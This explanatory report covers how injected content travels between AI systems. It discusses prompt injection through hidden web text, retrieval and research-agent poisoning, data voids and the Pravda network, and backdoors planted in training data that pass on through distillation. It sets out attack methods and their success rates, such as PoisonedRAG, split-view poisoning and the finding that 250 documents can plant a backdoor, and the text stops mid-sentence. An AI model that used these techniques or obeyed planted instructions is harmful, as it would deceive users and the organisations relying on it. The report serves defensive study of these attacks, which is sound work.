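# How content injected into one AI system spreads through other automated systems that trust it

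## What spreads, and between which systems

Injected content is text, images or data that an adversary places where an automated system will read it, such as in a web page, product review, email or shared file. It can cause that system to give a wrong answer or take a wrong action. It can also spread if the system repeats it in its output and another system uses that output without checking it. The content then reaches a place where the adversary could not have put it, and appears to come from a more trusted source. Connections of this kind are becoming more common. Companies already use AI systems to search, summarise, write software and answer customers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect these systems to interact increasingly with those of other organisations, including unknown ones.

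### The systems involved

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of text, its training data, by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. To answer a question, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts another. Its context is all the text it uses to make a prediction: the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents that other software has added. An adversary can target the training data, which shapes the model before anyone uses it, or the context, which changes with every request.

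Documents often enter a model's context through retrieval. A search program finds material relevant to the question, on the web or in a company's files, and adds it to the context before the model answers.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, editing files or running code. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop, where the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the context for the next round. Each round can therefore add text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work and results to each other.

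Recommendation systems rank products, videos or posts by what people have clicked, bought or rated, so an adversary may inject fake clicks and ratings rather than sentences. These systems need not contain a language model.

### Four steps from one system to the next

In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks a research agent to compare infusion pumps, and a purchasing agent drafts orders from the resulting report. A competitor puts up a web page falsely stating that the maker of one pump, the Tarrow, recalled it in March because of faulty valves. The claim reaches the hospital's order in four steps, which are the same for every route from one automated system (A) to another (B).

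1. The adversary's content enters system A. The research agent searches for safety records and retrieves the page.
2. A accepts it. The research agent treats the recall as a fact about the pump, where a careful reader would have seen an assertion by an unknown website.
3. A puts it out again, often reworded. The report now contains the sentence "The maker recalled the Tarrow in March over valve faults."
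4. B accepts A's output because it comes from A. The purchasing agent leaves the Tarrow off the order.

The payload is the part the adversary wants passed on, here the recall, and each transfer from one system to the next is a hop. One system trusts another if it is set up to use the other's output without checking it against anything else. The chain breaks wherever a step fails. For example, the research agent may never find the page or may leave the recall out of its report, or the purchasing agent may look the pump up in a regulator's database. How far a payload spreads depends on how often each step succeeds and how many systems read each output.

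System A may be a search index and system B an assistant that uses it to answer questions, or A may be a language model and B a later model trained on A's output. A and B may also be the same agent on different days, if it saves notes on Monday and loads them on Tuesday.

Much of the damage comes from the rewording in the third step. The false page had an unfamiliar address, carried advertising for a rival pump and had no link to any regulator, which were all clues to its quality. The report repeats the claim without those clues. The purchasing agent then reads the claim in the usual style of a source it always uses, perhaps next to accurate sentences about price and battery life. Rewording also makes any later clean-up harder, because a member of staff who discovers the false page and searches the hospital's files for its wording will find nothing. If three more agents read the report and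 restate the recall, a fourth may find what look like three independent sources. A footnote with the page's address would preserve part of the claim's provenance (the record of where a piece of content came from and what has handled it since), but it helps only if someone or something follows it.

### Claims, instructions and accidents

A payload can also be an instruction. Suppose the page about the Tarrow includes an instruction for AI systems to recommend the rival pump, written in white text on a white background so that human visitors can't see it. If the research agent follows the instruction, this is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a job applicant who hides a command in a CV so that the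 recruiter's screening system approves the application.

False claims and instructions spread differently. A claim survives summary and translation because its meaning is preserved. An instruction that the research agent ignores will usually be left out of its report, since it is irrelevant to pump safety. If the research agent obeys the instruction, the purchasing agent receives a report that favours the rival pump but doesn't contain the instruction. The command has become a claim in one step, so a filter that searches the report for commands will pass it. The instruction itself spreads further only if the research agent writes it out again, which self-copying payloads are designed to make it do.

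Sources differ on whether "prompt injection" covers misleading content as well as instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) treats "misleading content or harmful instructions" that an assistant encounters on a web page as part of one problem. Reserving the term for instructions is useful in practice because a defence that stops a model from following instructions on a web page does not stop it from relying on false information there.

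Both kinds of payload can arise without an adversary. An honest web author may mix up two model numbers and attach another pump's recall to the Tarrow, or the research agent may make the recall up. The error then spreads the same way the lie did. Instructions can also spread by accident. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies models that mishandle harmless leftovers in their input, such as to-do notes and formatting hints, and attributes many real failures to such leftovers. An editor's forgotten note to delete a row from a table might have the same effect on a report as a planted command. An adversary, however, can choose the payload and where to place it, and can try again after a failure.

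### Why models do not keep material and instructions apart

Older software had a version of this problem, called SQL injection, and largely fixed it. Websites once pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into a database command, so visitors could enter commands of their own. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because inside the model there is only the text so far and the next token.

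Developers label the parts of a context as their own instructions, the user's words or tool results, and they train models to give the instructions priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models and found no dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data in any of them. Neither rewriting the prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful.

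Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint, try to prove that the weakness lies in the design. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "write" yields the same list whether it stood in the developer's instructions or on a web page. Now let an ideal observer look at one such internal representation and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any observer can reach is

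error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 when they are distributed identically and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible observer is still wrong one time in twenty, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. From this and from the way models mix trusted and untrusted text in their calculations, Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that disguising a text, without changing its meaning, never alters what the model agrees to do.

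The proof is weaker than its headline claim because part of it rests on an assumption. The overlap is plain for tokens as they enter the model, but Pant and colleagues assume an overlap in the later stages, where the model has blended each token with its neighbours and where its decisions take shape. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when the passage is labelled as coming from someone else, which gives the assumption some independent support. The proof rules out a perfect guarantee, but it leaves room for practical defences that greatly reduce risk, and it does not apply to designs in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

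A boundary between material and instruction may not stop false claims from spreading. Pant and colleagues let a model's decisions depend on what a text means, because a model that ignored meaning could not answer questions about documents. The Tarrow recall works entirely through its meaning, so a model with a flawless boundary could still copy it into the report.

The missing boundary matters most when a model can do things that the author of the text cannot. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it stored usage statistics and the company kept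 its billing records. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging notes.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to keep them apart. Its code had been correct until the company gave it the extra permission. The hospital's purchasing agent is in a similar position. It is allowed to draft orders and the web page's author is not, yet the author's words can influence the order. Hardy proposed tying each permission to the particular file it was for. David C doubts that a comparable repair exists for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises designers to limit the harm a confused one can do.

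### Two cases older than language models

The classic demonstration of a payload passing from one trusted system to the next also involved a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the printed version of Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes a flaw he had planted in the C compiler. When the altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added an extra password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this trick, so he added a second one to hide it.

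The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version is compiled by an older one. Thompson's addition recognised the compiler's source code and inserted both alterations into the result. After compiling the altered source once and installing the binary as the official compiler, he could delete the addition from the source, and the compiler would put the flaw back whenever somebody rebuilt it from clean code. In the terms used above, A is the old compiler and B is every program it compiles, including later compilers. Programmers accepted the output because it came from the official compiler, and they could not find the flaw by inspecting the source. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who build it with tools they have not made themselves.

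Unlike his case, which was deliberate and produced exact copies, the second case, from September 2008, was an accident. What spread was a true but old story, without its original date. The Chicago Tribune had reported the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company in December 2002. Late on Saturday 6 September 2008, Pacific time, a link to the old article appeared under "Popular Stories" on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. According to domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008), the owner said that a single visit when traffic was very low had been enough to put it there.

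Google's news crawler, a program that fetches pages for the index, found the link at 10:36 that evening. In Google's account, *Update on United Airlines story*, Cohen (2008) explains that Google News indexed the article as new because it had no dateline and the date 7 September 2008 appeared above it on the page. According to records reported by domain-b, the crawler had fetched the same story earlier that week and apparently treated it as old, so the new link seems to be why it was treated as new this time.

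A person passed the story on next. On Monday morning a reporter for an investment newsletter searched the web for recent bankruptcies, found the article and sent a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals serve the financial industry. The newsletter's publisher said his colleague had relied on the date and on a current item about Hurricane Ike on the same page (Los Angeles Times, *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, 2008). The article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12, which could have alerted the reporter to the mistake. In a statement that Out-Law News quoted, the newspapers' owner complained that apparently nobody who passed the story on had read it.

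Carvalho, Klagge and Moench reconstructed what followed in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2009). The summary went to Bloomberg at about 10:53 Eastern time. United's shares began to plunge around 10:57 and touched $3 at 11:00, about three minutes before the headline appeared on Bloomberg's news terminals. Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29, about an hour before trading resumed at 12:30.

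Even after the correction, Nasdaq let the earlier trades stand, and United's shares closed 11.2 percent below the previous session's close. The false story was only about United, but the shares of four other large American airlines had also fallen by between a quarter and a third at their lowest points. Carvalho and colleagues used the overall stock market, other airline shares and the price of oil to estimate what United's share price would have been without the story. The actual price did not return to that level until the seventh day after the episode.

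## Web pages and documents that AI systems look up

An AI assistant with web search does the job of the reporter in the United Airlines episode, searching and summarising for anyone who asks it a question. An adversary can reach the assistant's users by publishing a page that it finds and relies on, without access to the model or the company that runs it.

### From a web page to an answer

Retrieval runs through five steps: indexing, matching, ranking, placing passages in the context, and answering. A planted page has to get through all five.

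In indexing, a crawler fetches pages, and the search system cuts them into passages and stores them. The adversary needs a crawler to visit their page, but crawlers may not visit a new website. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 web pages about invented topics and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Fifteen of the pages were on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine, and none of these pages appeared in an answer. Pages on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand appeared in 29 percent of answers, and pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 56 percent.

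Matching compares the question with the stored passages. Many systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They convert the question too, and compute

score = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

where Q is the question, T is a passage, f and g are the programs that convert them, and Sim measures how alike the two lists are. The adversary therefore wants wording close to the question. That is difficult against an agent, which turns one question into several search queries that outsiders don't see.

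The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the top few. Web search engines also weigh a site's reputation and how recent a page is. The false recall notice for the Tarrow pump would be ranked against the maker's pages and the regulator's. The software then places the winning passages in the model's context. Some systems copy in whole pages and others only the short extract that appears under a search result, so a false claim near the bottom of a long page may never reach the model. Finally, the model writes its answer, where the planted claim competes with the other passages and whatever the model learned in training.

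### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reduces these steps to two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the planted text must be among the passages that the system selects for the target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the adversary's chosen answer when given only the planted text. Text that meets one condition can fail the other. A copy of the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer, while a persuasive false passage may share few words with the question.

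Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. They had GPT-4 write a false passage of about 30 words, checked whether it led a model to the chosen answer, and had GPT-4 try again if it did not. Two attempts were usually enough. They then put the question in front of the passage.

They tried this on 100 factual questions, planting five texts for each question in a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions. Planted texts that didn't address one of the conditions did worse. When they contained only the question, the system retrieved them every time, but the attack succeeded for only 3 percent of questions. When they contained the false passage without the question in front, they made up about half of the retrieved passages, and the attack succeeded for 69 percent.

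These models are now old, and the set-up favoured the adversary. The system retrieved five passages per question and the adversary had planted five for each, so the model's context usually held almost nothing but planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used only one planted text per question and still reported higher success than earlier attacks. Both experiments put the text straight into the database, whereas on the live web an adversary must first get a page indexed and ranked.

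### Planted text and research agents

An adversary can skip much of that work by adding to a page that search engines already rank highly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches on one question and write a long report with sources. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, antivirus software and restaurants. The agents wrote their own searches but repeatedly retrieved the same pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. Such pages made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs that three openly available agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

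Zhang and colleagues altered the search results on their way to the agent, to keep falsehoods off the live web. They added as few as 13 words to the extract from one page. The altered extract reached the agent in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and 38 to 51 percent of the reports from those runs mentioned the name that the added words promoted. One report described Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, as "highly recommended" for Mexican food near Austin and cited a Reddit thread. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, in which the added words made up at most 4 percent of the text, the rate of mentions was still 30 to 53 percent.

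The effect was smaller on medical questions. After the press covered an early version of the work, a Reddit forum on supplements recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 supplement questions, and one altered page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10 percent of the time. They could not run the attack on OpenAI's and Google's commercial agents, whose searches run on the companies' own servers.

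Promoting a restaurant that nobody has written about is easier than overturning a fact, so other researchers have tested false pages that compete with true ones. *SafeSearch* (2025) inserted one unreliable website, written by a language model, into real search results. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the highest success rate across *SafeSearch*'s 300 test cases was 90.5 percent and that hard-to-verify claims did the most damage. *DRNOISE* (2026) left the true records available to the agents and added one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer. With that answer available, the agents did not consistently look up the records and act on them.

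The evidence is mixed on whether planting more than one false page helps an attacker. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open frameworks and Google's Gemini Deep Research, and counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion. The authority of the source made a substantial difference, but its search rank and any documents beyond the first made little. The survey describes an experiment called Breadcrumbing, in which a single false page often failed because the agent cross-checked it. Success rose significantly when every search returned another piece of the same story. These results may be compatible, because several false pages seen at once may add little to the first, while an agent that finds the claim again in a new search has a reason to stop checking.

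### Data voids

An adversary has the least competition in a data void, a topic or question on which few reliable pages exist. The system picks the best passages available, even if they are all poor. If 10,000 sound pages discuss a drug and the system keeps five, a planted page has to outrank nearly all of them. If only three pages mention the drug, the system keeps all three, including the planted one. The model's training data is also unlikely to have covered the topic, so the model has little information that contradicts the claim. An ordinary page of search results would have shown the user a few blogs and no reputable source, but the assistant's fluent paragraph can hide how weak the sources are.

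An adversary can look for an existing void or create one. Guerra and colleagues tested five methods that earlier research had described for search engines: false details about breaking news, newly coined terms, old terms with a new meaning, unusual names for familiar things, and questions that presuppose a conspiracy. On one page, they claimed that small aircraft are always red and cited a fictitious safety study. To test it, they asked models why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. Overall, 31 percent of the 504 answers used, cited or listed the planted page. False details about news worked best. Conspiracy questions worked worst, perhaps because loaded questions triggered the models' safeguards.

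Of these answers, seven only listed the page among their sources, and 40 hedged or warned that the claim was unverified. The other 109, about 22 percent of all answers, passed on the content without a warning. Sceptical questions drew more warnings but did not reliably keep the page out of the answers. The figures apply to people who have already picked up the planted term or claim and ask about it, so an adversary would have to spread the term first, for example on a parents' forum.

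### The Pravda network

Researchers have argued about data voids most in the case of the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers kept the network out of their training data, puts it at more than 190 sites and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Much of the network's material comes from elsewhere. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports an analysis by Katharina Bews, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, of the network's German edition. The edition has published over 800,000 articles in three years, and 80 percent of its sources are Telegram channels, including those of Russian state media. Telegram posts thus reappear as news articles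 that search engines can index.

Writing for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network publishes to influence chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 falsehoods and found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time (The Daily Declaration, 2025). Such a figure depends on what counts as repeating a claim. In a 2024 audit of Russian narratives, NewsGuard found that 152 of 570 answers stated a false claim as fact and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer. It counted both kinds, for a rate of nearly 32 percent, but the rate would have been 27 percent if it had excluded the answers with disclaimers.

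Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported far lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions each, repeating every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the false answers did not visibly come from the network.

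The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked about falsehoods that the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote five more about details that hardly anyone but Pravda had covered, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. They also added three about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. All 34 links came from the ten narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids. They reasoned that if Russian operators had succeeded in "grooming" the models by flooding the web, Pravda should have turned up on the broad questions too.

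They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. On NewsGuard's own five questions, the four chatbots linked to Pravda in 14 of 160 answers, about 9 percent. This figure is still hard to compare directly with NewsGuard's, because an answer can link to a site in order to debunk it, or repeat its claims without a link.

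The result is good evidence against a broad effect on the models but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because an operator who deliberately filled voids would leave the same pattern of links appearing on obscure questions but not on well-covered ones. According to an article on Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, the two findings are compatible. Leaked papers from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, bear more directly on intent. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly edits meant partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plan does not show that any chatbot changed its answers.

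Audits reported in 2026 again produced very different rates. NDR's journalists found that chatbots named Pravda as a source for two of 30 queries. Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked about seven prominent Russian narratives. Channel 24's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude were largely accurate, while Alice, a model from the Russian company Yandex, reproduced Kremlin narratives in 86 percent of its answers in Russian. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models, concentrating on claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52 percent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). GDI, which deliberately tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage, found the highest rates for Western models. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports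 that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of 128 answers each.

Except for Alice, the pattern fits the data-void explanation, although the audits used different models and GDI's "contested or false" category is broader than false claims alone. The questions were also chosen to expose a weakness, so the results can't show how often ordinary users get such answers. Alyukov and colleagues expect these answers to be rare, because a user must ask something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must also fail.

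### Bixonimania

A Swedish experiment followed a made-up eye condition, bixonimania, through several systems. Its inventor, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, works at the research organisation Chalmers Industriteknik, according to Smithsonian Magazine. She explained in Nature's *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* that she wanted doctors to recognise the condition as fake from its name, since "mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye condition would have. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates the first two blog posts to 15 March 2024 and two preprints (papers without peer review) to 26 April and 6 May. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one preprint thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy".

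Chatbots were presenting the disease as real within weeks, according to The Slop News. Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. That speed suggests the chatbots found the disease through web search, since a new model usually takes months to train and release. Osmanovic Thunström had created a data void by coining the name, then filled it herself.

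Some of the answers may reflect the wording of the question more than the planted papers. The fact-checking site Lenz cites a Mount Sinai study in which chatbots repeated made-up medical terms that researchers had put in fictional patient cases. A chatbot that links to the preprints has clearly retrieved them, but one that only elaborates on the name may be making up the details.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Their paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. According to aicentral, Osmanovic Thunström's explanation is that researchers use AI tools to compile citations and don't check them. If that happened here, the claim passed from a preprint through an AI tool into a journal. Either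 way, the invented disease now had a peer-reviewed source, which a reader or a search engine may well rank above a preprint.

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, nearly two years after the preprints appeared, and only because Nature had asked about it. Chatbots still gave conflicting answers about the condition. Futurism reports that ChatGPT described it to Nature as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" and a few days later described it as real.

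### AI-written pages as sources

People planted the papers on bixonimania, but AI systems also write pages that other AI systems cite. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that its AI writes. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that the Guardian found Grokipedia content in GPT-5.2's answers, and that such content has appeared in Claude's answers too. In the Guardian's test, according to Tech Digest, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times across more than a dozen questions, mostly on obscure topics. A new encyclopaedia would have the least competition on such topics, as would any other page in a data void.

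Storyboard18 reports that the analytics firm Ahrefs counted more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses that referred to Grokipedia. The count alone doesn't show how often ChatGPT refers to Grokipedia, because that depends on how many responses Ahrefs checked. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, quoting The Verge, reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tend to show Grokipedia beside several other sources, while ChatGPT often cites it among its first sources.

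A claim can return this way to an AI system that has already used it. For example, Grokipedia's AI might copy an unsupported statement from a web page into an entry, ChatGPT might repeat the entry to a user, and the user might post the answer on a blog. When Grokipedia's AI next searches for material on the subject, it could find both the blog and the original page, and the statement would appear to have two sources. The Guardian's test documents the step from Grokipedia to ChatGPT. The step from ChatGPT back to Grokipedia is harder to observe because people who paste an answer into a web page often don't mention where they got it.

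An adversary could use this route without access to Grokipedia, by editing Wikipedia, which is open to anyone. Early reviewers found that many Grokipedia entries closely mirrored Wikipedia's. If Grokipedia's AI copied a false sentence before Wikipedia's editors removed it, the sentence could remain on Grokipedia.

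## Poisoned training data and models trained on other models' output

A planted web page can mislead a search assistant only while the assistant can find it. If the page ends up in a model's training data, it can change the model itself, and deleting the page later won't undo that change. The change can also spread to other models, because developers now train many models on text from earlier models.

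### How planted text gets into training data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns to behave as an assistant from a much smaller set of example requests and good answers. At both stages, it learns from false passages as well as true ones.

In data poisoning, an adversary places examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. Often they want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. A developer who tests the model without the trigger won't see the behaviour.

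*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply add material to well-known datasets. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. In split-view poisoning, the adversary changes the image at an address after the dataset's makers have looked at it, so later users download a different one. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets, for $60. In LAION-400M, that would be about 40,000 images.

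Their other method, frontrunning, works on datasets that copy Wikipedia at intervals. The adversary adds a false sentence to an article shortly before the dataset copies it, so the copy keeps the sentence even if an editor soon removes it from Wikipedia. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate from the 2023 work that an adversary could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, equal to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers and recommended defences, so some of these attacks may no longer work.

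Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. Companies often buy it from vendors, whose contractors write the examples at home with little supervision, and an adversary could pay a few of them to write malicious ones. Some chatbots also learn from their users' feedback, which gives every user some influence over the model.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a share of the training data, typically 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who had to poison a fixed share would soon need an unrealistic number of documents, and the largest models looked the safest. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

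The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text. Each document opened with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

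The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the attack on the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

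Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. It probably also helped that the trigger appeared in no clean document, so the rest of the data didn't train the model to respond to it differently.

The pattern held in smaller experiments. The researchers continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on poisoned data to add a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

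The result has several limits. The pretraining experiments used harmless behaviours, writing gibberish and German, and more complicated behaviours may need more data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and they put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas a real adversary would have to get it past the developer's selection and filtering.

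The figure of 250 is an even weaker guide to how many pages it would take to teach a model a false claim. A model trained on 250 pages about the invented recall of the Tarrow pump may also be trained on the maker's own pages and the regulator's records. Those would counter the false claim, whereas no clean document countered the trigger.

### From a poisoned model to the next one

A poisoned model can reach other systems when people copy it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build their tools on openly shared models. A backdoor in such a model may carry over into those tools.

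In distillation, only a model's output passes to the next model. A developer collects prompts, has one model (the teacher) answer them, and trains another (the student) to give the same answers. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Its training examples are synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. Some developers also give the student the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities hold more information than the text. If the teacher recommends one pump with a probability of 51 percent and would otherwise have named the Tarrow, the probabilities show that the choice was close, which the student couldn't learn from the text of that answer.

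The student's training treats the teacher's answers as correct, so trust is part of the procedure. The adversary has poisoned the teacher's data and has no access to the student's. How much poison the student receives therefore depends on what the developer asks:

biased examples = N × q × b

where N is the number of prompts, q is the share of prompts on the subject of the bias, and b is the share of the teacher's answers on that subject that show the bias.

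Suppose that a poisoned teacher model mentions the false recall in half of its answers about infusion pumps (b = 0.5), and that one prompt in 500 is about infusion pumps (q = 0.002). A developer who collects a million answers then gets 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 1,000 biased examples. The adversary can raise b by planting more text, but only to 1, which would double the count. The developer's choice of prompts determines q.

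Poisoned models tend to include the payload in very few of their answers to ordinary prompts. For *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used several standard attacks to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on data that was 2 percent poisoned. When the models answered general-purpose prompts, the payload appeared in 1.1 percent of answers in one test and in less than 0.5 percent in every other, although most of the models misbehaved reliably when a prompt touched on the right subject or contained the trigger. To find out why, the researchers examined more than four million prompts from public datasets and found that at most 0.24 percent of the prompts in any dataset concerned the poisoned subjects. Backdoors are especially unlikely to spread, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to include it in a prompt. When the researchers trained a series of models,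 each on the output of the one before, the standard attacks were much less successful after the first model.

Measuring the effect of the 1,000 biased examples would require training the student, because its case differs from the 2025 experiment with 250 documents in three ways. First, each of the 250 documents taught the same link between one rare trigger and gibberish, while the student learns from conflicting examples, since another 1,000 answers about pumps don't mention a recall. Second, the models in the experiment were trained from scratch, while a student has often finished its pretraining and gets only a little further training. Third, the backdoor counted as successful if a trigger set off gibberish, but what matters for the student is how often it would repeat the recall in normal use.

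### When the student's prompts match the poison

The same formula shows when the amount of poisoned data can grow. If a company distils the poisoned teacher into an assistant for hospital purchasing, one prompt in ten might be about infusion pumps. A million prompts would then produce 50,000 biased examples.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) tests whether poisoned training data can affect a student model that learns from the poisoned teacher model's answers. The adversary controls a few of the contractors who write the teacher's fine-tuning examples, and wants the student to advertise an invented company, Gibble, whenever it summarises a product review. The teacher, Google's Gemma2-9B, learned from 10,000 examples, 25 of them poisoned. The student, the smaller Gemma2-2B, learned from the teacher's answers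 to 5,000 prompts, 500 for each of ten tasks, including summarising reviews.

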